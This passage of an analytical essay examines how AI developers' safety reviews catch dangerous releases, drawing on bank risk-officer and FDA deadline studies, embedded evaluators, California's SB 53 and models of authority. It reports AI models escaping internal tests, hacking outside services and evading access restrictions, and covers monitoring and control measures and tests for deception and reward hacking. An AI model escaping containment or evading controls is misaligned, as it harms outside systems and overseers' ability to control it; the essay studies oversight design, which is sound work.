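The sample covered 72 large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2010. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 13 days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next. The index has no natural unit, so the direction of these results means more than the size of the coefficients.

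A cautious board may both promote the risk officer and avoid risky mortgages. The bank then does well in the crisis, but the promotion may have had nothing to do with it. Ellul and Yerramilli used each bank's earlier score to predict its later risk, and compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of cultural differences that never change. But if a board became nervous in 2005, that might have changed both the risk officer's pay and the bank's lending, and these methods wouldn't rule that out.

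The bias could also go the other way. A bank that plans to take bigger risks has more reason to hire a powerful risk officer, which would make her look less effective than she is.

The six items measure a risk officer's rank, pay and attention from the board. None records whether the officer ever stopped anything, so the study supports only the claim that banks with a high-ranking risk officer tended to avoid the worst losses. I would be wary of copying the pay items directly, and an AI developer should be too.

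High pay gives a safety lead status, but if it comes largely in company shares, it also gives her a personal stake in the next launch.

### What deadlines did to drug reviewers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more power to block a product than any safety team at an AI developer, because nobody can legally sell a new drug in the United States without its approval. Its record with deadlines suggests that this power doesn't protect the quality of its reviews.

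Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency works to deadlines. It aimed to finish most standard reviews within twelve months, later ten, and urgent ones within six. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2005, and found that after the deadlines were introduced, approvals bunched up in the weeks just before them.

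Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high. The odds of the manufacturer discontinuing at least one form of the drug were 3.3 times as high.

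The first of these figures, an odds ratio of 5.5, is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8. If companies withdrew 2% of the other drugs, a ratio of 5.5 would mean they withdrew about 10% of the drugs approved near a deadline, but the confidence interval would put that share anywhere from under 3% to about 36%.

FDA staff disputed the data and the findings in a letter to the same journal a few months later. Carpenter and his co-authors replied that they still found the association in a new analysis. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion that usually happens late in a review.

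Difficult drugs take longer to review, which could explain part of the pattern even if reviewers didn't rush. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after their deadlines, and many of those were presumably difficult too.

Drugs were not approved automatically when the deadline passed, and FDA reviewers could reject them or take longer. If the association is causal, the wish to meet a target was enough to make a powerful regulator less careful. A safety team facing a public launch date has less power than the FDA and is probably under more pressure. A veto would therefore help less than it seems to if the date stays fixed while the tests run late. A developer could instead agree beforehand to move the launch date whenever reviewers receive the model late or engineers change it after testing.

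### METR's staff inside Anthropic

AI developers are now letting outsiders in to check their work. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

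Embedding outside testers in a company mainly widens what they can check. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late to catch incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Testers working in the company's office can check this, which they couldn't do with only a finished model.

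Access should also help detection, because METR's staff have their own expertise and aren't responsible for a launch. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

The right to publish has also improved. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic cannot block METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), though it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

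The first results under better access were less open than these terms suggest. Anthropic had the right to remove everything from the earlier review but removed nothing. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

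Access partly explains the apparent contradiction. The earlier reviewers had seen much less, so they had less confidential information to reveal. With deeper access, evaluators learn more but may be able to publish a smaller share of it. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence. But METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers would especially want to see it for themselves.

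None of this gives METR the power to stop a release. Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to people at AI companies. The essay dates from September, before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, but those terms don't remove the main objection. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors can grow too close to a bank, but they work for a government that the bank can't dismiss.

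METR does have one source of leverage, because people would notice if Anthropic ended their arrangement. That would probably deter Anthropic from ending it over one critical report, but it might not deter the company from releasing a model that METR had doubts about, particularly if METR couldn't publish the most worrying evidence.

### OpenAI's shorter pilots

OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The work covers training, evaluations and internal deployment, so it reaches places that a check before release would miss.

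Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's premises examining the company's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the aim is to learn how well those tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. The pilot is a useful contribution to detection. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results on alignment tests, but an equally deceptive model would have passed if the tests didn't measure its kind of deception.

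The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research negotiated the right to disclose the conditions and limits it worked under. If OpenAI refuses to show it part of the internal deployment, Apollo can tell readers that it saw less than it needed, and they can give a reassuring report less weight.

Altman had promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge Altman made on 12 September, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it.

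The time limits are also a weakness. If a new training method makes a model deceptive in the fifth month, Apollo's team may already have left, and OpenAI decides whether to invite it back. OpenAI can't dictate the conclusions, but an assessor who hopes for a second contract has a reason to be gentle in the first report. As at Anthropic, the assessors can't stop a launch.

### Legal protection for reviewers

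California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some people who work on safety at frontier developers. They may report certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate, and a developer may not punish them for it or use a contract to prevent it. OpenAI says in Lehane's statement that it has supported the law.

The protection covers employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must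 also run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to whoever made the report, and inform their officers and directors at least every quarter.

These terms clearly cover a reviewer who fears a bioweapon. They probably don't cover someone worried that a model misleads users about whether it finished their work, unless releasing it would also break the law. It's also unclear whether they cover a product engineer who learns that colleagues skipped a review, although other Californian law protects employees who report illegal conduct more generally. METR's staff at Anthropic aren't Anthropic employees.

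Another part of SB 53 may matter more for refusals. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A reviewer can therefore tell an executive that a launch would break the law as well as company policy. In earlier research, ethics staff said that regulatory arguments were particularly persuasive at companies with strong legal departments.

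That gives a refusal some force, but only as much as the framework itself does. If the framework leaves the decision to the chief executive, overruling a reviewer doesn't violate it. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. A $1 million penalty is small compared with the revenue from a flagship model, so the embarrassment of a case would probably deter a developer more than the fine.

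The whistleblower rules mostly help after a refusal has failed. They let a reviewer take her evidence to someone her employer doesn't control, which might have helped when a company's board learned about a release too late. But SB 53 doesn't let the attorney general approve models before release, and a launch could be over before an investigation has properly begun.

### The White House deadlines

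The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September 2026, asks for some of the same things without legal backing. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

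Meeting the December deadline may change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have safety teams and outside evaluators. It could do more at a company with a weaker safety function, where a new team might examine models that nobody had examined before. But forming a team doesn't give it the right to hold back a release.

The auditors might improve detection if they get enough access and know what to look for. But companies have to hire them before the standards for internal controls are due. A company in a hurry may therefore choose an auditor that is available in December over one that can recognise a dangerous model, and it may agree to terms that leave out things the standards later cover.

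The commitments are voluntary, so a company can interpret them loosely or abandon them. It would then have to explain itself to a president who made the signing a public event, which puts real pressure on the company as long as he stays interested. The January standards could make it easier to stop a release if they require each company to name the person who can hold one and to record who overrules that person and why.

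## How each posture changes the chance of catching a dangerous release

A helpful safety team may hear about more dangerous releases, while a team with a firm veto may stop more of the ones it hears about. Multiplying the three things a release check has to get right gives a way to compare them:

share caught = reach × detection × stopping power

Each factor covers only the dangerous releases that passed the step before it. Reach, the share of dangerous releases that get a review, can be well below the share of all launches that get one, since people tend to skip checks on rushed or unusual work.

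The table compares three imaginary teams. The numbers are invented, because nobody has published such figures for an AI developer.

| Safety team | Reach | Detection | Stopping power | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict gatekeeper | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 37.8% |
| Enabler without authority | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 28.5% |
| Early partner with a real veto | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 57.4% |

Out of 100 dangerous releases, the enabler recognises about 71 and the strict gatekeeper only 42. The gatekeeper still stops more of them, because the company usually ignores the enabler. The early partner recognises slightly fewer than the enabler and is slightly less likely than the gatekeeper to stop those it recognises, but it stops far more overall than either.

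The strict gatekeeper can lose a lot of cooperation before the weak enabler overtakes it. With detection at 0.70 and stopping power at 0.90, it catches 63% of whatever reaches it, so the two teams are level when

reach × 0.63 = 0.285, or reach ≈ 0.45

In this example, the company would be better off with friendly reviewers it can ignore only if engineers kept more than half of all dangerous releases away from the gatekeeper. The enabler would also match the gatekeeper if it gained enough authority to raise its stopping power above 0.53.

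A team usually gains most by improving its weakest factor. Increasing the enabler's reach from 0.95 to 1 would raise the share of dangerous releases it catches by only 1.5 percentage points, while increasing its stopping power from 0.40 to 0.50 would add about 7 points.

### When refusals reduce reach

The table holds reach fixed, but the worry about blockers is that their refusals reduce their later reach. Suppose a team starts with a reach of 0.95, loses one percentage point of reach for every percentage point of requests it refuses, and keeps its stopping power at 0.90. Stricter reviewers recognise more of the dangers they see but also refuse more harmless requests. The numbers in this example are also invented.

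| Requests refused | Detection | Reach | Share caught | Share caught if reach stays at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 40.5% | 51.3% |
| 35% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 37.8% | 59.9% |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.45 | 30.0% | 63.3% |

Of the four policies, refusing 20% of requests catches the most dangerous releases. At higher refusal rates, reviewers lose more dangerous releases to evasion than they gain through closer scrutiny. This result depends on how strongly teams react to refusals. If each percentage point of refusals reduced the share of releases reviewed by only half a point, refusing 35% would be best. The true effect may be smaller still, because the evidence that refusals by themselves drive teams away is weak. Slow reviews could reduce the share of releases reviewed as much as strict ones.

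The last column shows what happens if teams can't avoid the check. A developer could program the computers that run its models to load only approved versions. When reviewers approve a model, the system would record a digital fingerprint of its weights and a list of the tools it may use. Before loading a model, the system would compare both records with what the engineer is trying to run, and refuse to load it if anything differed. A retrained version would have a different fingerprint and need its own approval. Engineers who disliked the reviewers would still have to go to them, so stricter reviews would no longer lead to fewer releases being reviewed.

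OpenAI already has a narrower control of this kind for research. According to 日本時事新聞, if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, work on it stops automatically, without anyone having to submit anything.

Teams that resent being forced to submit their product for review may describe it vaguely and answer only the questions on the form, which lowers detection. With reach at 0.95, the gatekeeper in the example would still do better than before unless detection fell below about 0.44. The larger problem is that somebody must have the power to switch the control off in an emergency, and an executive in a hurry may call many launches emergencies.

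### Flagship launches and smaller changes

Hardly anyone could hide a flagship launch from its reviewers. If reach is 1 for all three imaginary teams, the strict gatekeeper catches 63% of dangerous releases, the early partner 64% and the enabler without authority 30%. The first two are nearly the same, so a developer worried only about flagship launches should care much more about its reviewers' authority than their popularity.

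The results are different for updates, such as fine-tuning a model (training it further on a narrower set of examples) or connecting it to a new tool. Suppose the gatekeeper hears about only 30% of these changes, the enabler 85% and the early partner 80%. The gatekeeper then catches 19% of dangerous updates, the enabler 26% and the partner 51%. The enabler has little power but still catches more than the strict gatekeeper, because the gatekeeper seldom knows that anything has changed.

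Under OpenAI's governance framework, the company reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or a new integration raises the risk. The six-month review happens whether or not a product team speaks up, but the other revisions depend on someone recognising that an apparently small change matters.

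A launch review, whatever its posture, cannot catch harm that a model does before launch. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the models involved in July's break-out from OpenAI's internal tests hacked four unnamed services as well as Hugging Face. Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was still developing had broken into another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its set-up, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

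Limited internal use can still give reviewers a second chance to catch problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. Tests before deployment had missed some of the model's unwanted behaviour. During monitored use by staff, it got around restrictions on its outside access and posted its results on a public website. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored staff access.

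In the formula's terms, OpenAI had reach and stopping power, but its initial tests lacked detection. A second check can catch some of what the first one misses. If the strict gatekeeper misses 62.2% of dangerous releases and monitored internal use catches 30% of those, the share caught rises from 37.8% to 56.5%, nearly as high as the early partner's share alone. The gain would be smaller if both checks tended to miss the same problems. The second check works only after the model has started acting, so it suits mistakes that a company can undo.

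### What people tell a reviewer who can refuse

Early partners reach more releases partly because people share information with them. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) examines the same problem between chief executives and company boards. In its model, the board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board can also monitor him more closely. He may withhold information from an independent board because it is a tougher monitor. A company can therefore do better with a board that is friendlier to management.

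In an example with invented numbers, a chief executive gains 10 from a board's advice but must reveal his plan's weaknesses to get it. He loses 40 if the board rejects the plan, which it would do only if it knew the weaknesses. An independent board that knew them would reject the plan half the time, an expected loss of 20, so he keeps quiet. A friendly board would reject it one time in ten, an expected loss of 4, so he reveals them. Only the friendly board therefore stops any bad plans, even though the independent board is much more willing to reject them.

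This fits an AI developer when the product team knows something that reviewers can't easily discover, such as an unrecorded odd test result. It fits less well when reviewers can test the model themselves, and not at all when the team is unaware of the danger. Adams and Ferreira also ask what kind of board is best for a company. A dangerous model may harm people who have no stake in the company's profits, so a level of friendliness that suits shareholders could be too lenient for everyone else.

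A veto doesn't always give people a reason to hide things. In *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) study a government agency whose overseer can only veto new regulations and sees only some of the work behind them. They find that the agency has no incentive to conceal its activities, but it puts too much effort into work the overseer can see and too little into the rest. Oversight can still improve the regulations overall.

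The difference probably arises because the overseers can do different things with the information they receive. A board can use the chief executive's disclosures to interfere with his plans, while visible effort helps the agency win approval. A product team awaiting a simple yes or no from reviewers might therefore be quite open with them and still serve them badly, by producing a thick evaluation report but spending little time on whether the evaluations measured the right thing.

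### A veto without enough information

Reviewers can also have the right to refuse a release but seldom use it because they don't know enough. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", actual control over the decision. In their theory, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects whose value neither knows at first. Each puts effort into learning the values, and the boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

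If the boss learns the facts, she picks her favourite project. If only the subordinate learns them, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves it because choosing blindly would be worse. If neither learns anything, they do nothing. Suppose the boss is a safety lead with a 30% chance of learning the facts (E = 0.3), and the subordinate is a product team with an 80% chance (e = 0.8). The safety lead decides 30% of the time, and the team gets its way 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8), even though she could overrule it every time.

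Her real authority shrinks as her workload grows, since she has less time to investigate each project. If the technical control described above raises reach from 0.60 to 0.95 for all releases, reviewers receive 58% more requests. Without extra staff, they may approve many of them after barely looking.

Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that the sooner a product will become obsolete, the more likely a boss is to approve it after a cursory investigation. They point out that company directors usually have to rubber-stamp an annual report if they get involved only when the documents arrive. They also suggest, without working it out formally, that a late proposal could be a warning sign, because a subordinate gains most from leaving his boss little time to review a plan when she would dislike it. Safety reviewers could therefore give late submissions extra scrutiny, if the launch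 date can move.

The theory also covers what the subordinate chooses to tell. Let b be what the product team gains from its favourite plan, and β the fraction of that gain it would get from the reviewers' favourite. Ignoring the cost of the team's own effort, its expected gain is

E × βb + (1 − E) × e × b

Sharing information with the reviewers makes them better informed, which raises E. The team's gain changes in proportion to β − e as E rises, so the team shares information if β is greater than e and withholds it if β is smaller. For example, a team with a 60% chance of working out its own best plan (e = 0.6) would share information if the reviewers' version gave it 80% of what it wanted (β = 0.8), but not if their version gave it 30%.

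Offering a good alternative therefore helps a reviewer get information as well as soften a refusal. A reviewer who can suggest a limited trial raises β. The theory also helps explain why an adviser without a veto may hear more. In the theory, a team that nobody can overrule loses nothing by helping her understand the project. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this last result would hold in richer versions of the theory, for instance if the bargaining involved money.

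Aghion and Tirole's assumptions fit routine product decisions better than catastrophic ones. The boss in their paper approves what she doesn't understand because, on average, the subordinate's project still benefits her. A reviewer who thinks an unexamined model might help kill thousands of people should refuse until she knows more. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one project would harm the boss, who can then withhold approval until the subordinate proves that his proposal isn't that one.

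This is close to asking for a safety case, in which the team must show that its model is acceptably safe. But the footnote assumes the boss can check the evidence instantly and without effort. A team can supply a log of every tool a model has used, but nobody can supply such easily checked proof that a model won't deceive its users.

Aghion and Tirole also treat the subordinate's initiative as valuable, so a boss may do better by interfering less. They contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong and closer monitoring improves behaviour. Product design fits their theory, but skipping a required review looks more like the second kind. A safety team can reasonably leave design to engineers and still check every launch record.

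### What teams choose to submit

Teams decide when their work is ready for review, and some give up before asking, so reviewers don't see a random sample of projects. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) analyses this choice for firms that need a regulator's approval. Only the firm knows whether its product is more or less promising. It can run up to two tests, whose results are public, and then submit the product or abandon it. Tests and submissions cost money. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm and can only approve or reject.

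This example of how errors arise uses invented values that satisfy the theory's conditions. Quality runs from 0 to 1, and the regulator requires an expected quality of at least 0.35. A promising product starts at 0.33 and a weaker one at 0.17. One successful test raises these to 0.43 and 0.29, so the regulator would like to approve only the promising product, but she sees the same test result for both and can't tell them apart.

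If a fifth of all products are promising, the average quality of those with one success is 0.33, which is too low for the regulator to approve them all. In one of the theory's two outcomes, firms with weaker products submit after a single success only 61% of the time and otherwise test again, which raises the average submission to exactly her standard of 0.35. She rejects just often enough to stop the weaker firms from always submitting. Even so, 55% of these early submissions are below her standard, and she approves most of them.

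When submitting costs less, the regulator rejects more early submissions, because a submission is then a weaker sign that the firm believes in its product. With a test cost of 0.004, lowering the submission cost from 0.20 to 0.15 raises the share of early submissions she rejects from 14% to 26%. Mistaken approvals fall from 47% to 40% of early submissions, while mistaken rejections of promising products rise from 6% to 12%.

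A safety team that shortens its forms should therefore expect more weak proposals and be ready to refuse more of them. But in Carpenter and Ting's theory, firms can't bypass review, because they can't sell anything without approval. At an AI developer, an easier process might also bring in teams that would otherwise have skipped it, and this could outweigh the other effects.

Carpenter and Ting tested some of their predictions on American drug approvals. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they measured mistakes by the length of the serious label revisions later listed in a government report. For 1,071 more recent drugs, they used later withdrawal in another highly developed country, which happened to 6.1%. In both datasets, among large firms whose drugs took a long time to develop, more experience was associated with fewer apparent mistakes, as the theory predicts. The prediction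 that more experience would be associated with more mistakes when development was short got only mixed support.

These measures are indirect, since a drug can need a new warning even if approving it wasn't a mistake. The comparison with AI developers is also weak, because drug trials in the theory are public, whereas a product team could run ten tests and show reviewers only the best three. Unlike the regulator in the theory, an internal reviewer can also run her own tests, ask for more evidence or watch the product after launch. Carpenter and Ting name all three as possible extensions.

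### The cost of holding safe releases

The formula for the share of dangerous releases caught leaves out releases that reviewers were wrong to hold. A team could reach 100% by refusing every release, so those mistaken holds have to count too.

In medicine, approving a dangerous drug and delaying a useful one can both do serious harm. Carpenter and Ting cite an FDA scientist's memorandum that linked the painkiller Vioxx to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths, compared with use of similar drugs. Critics of the FDA estimated that the delay of a heart drug, alprenolol, had caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting warn that this estimate lacked a rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no study confirming it. Patients who die because a drug is unavailable are harder to count than those who die after taking one, so a regulator will probably hear more about her mistaken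 approvals than her mistaken delays.

The earlier table can show the downside of extra strictness. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 releases, 10 of them dangerous, and a technical control keeps reach at 0.95 for all of them. The company carries out 90% of refusals, whether they are right or wrong.

| Requests refused | Dangerous releases held | Safe releases held |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1 | 166 |
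| 35% | 6.0 | 293 |

Moving from 20% to 35% holds about 127 more safe releases and catches less than one more dangerous release, or roughly 150 wrongly held releases for each extra catch. If a wrongful hold costs $1 million, the stricter policy is justified only when stopping a dangerous release is worth more than about $150 million. That would make sense for a catastrophe of the kind California's law describes, with more than $1 billion in damage, but not for a fault that misleads some users until the company fixes it next week. A developer should therefore set a much lower threshold for refusing a release when it fears irreversible harm than when it fears an ordinary defect.

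Besides costing money, holding back a model that finds software flaws keeps it from people who would fix them, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have only a brief period in which AI gives them an advantage. Developers can reduce this harm by giving access to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

Reviewers often have to decide before they know whether they are being too cautious or too lenient. When OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August, it did not yet know whether the model had reached the Critical threshold. If its later tests had shown that the model was below the threshold, the pause would have looked like a false alarm, even though it would have been just as reasonable given the evidence available in August.
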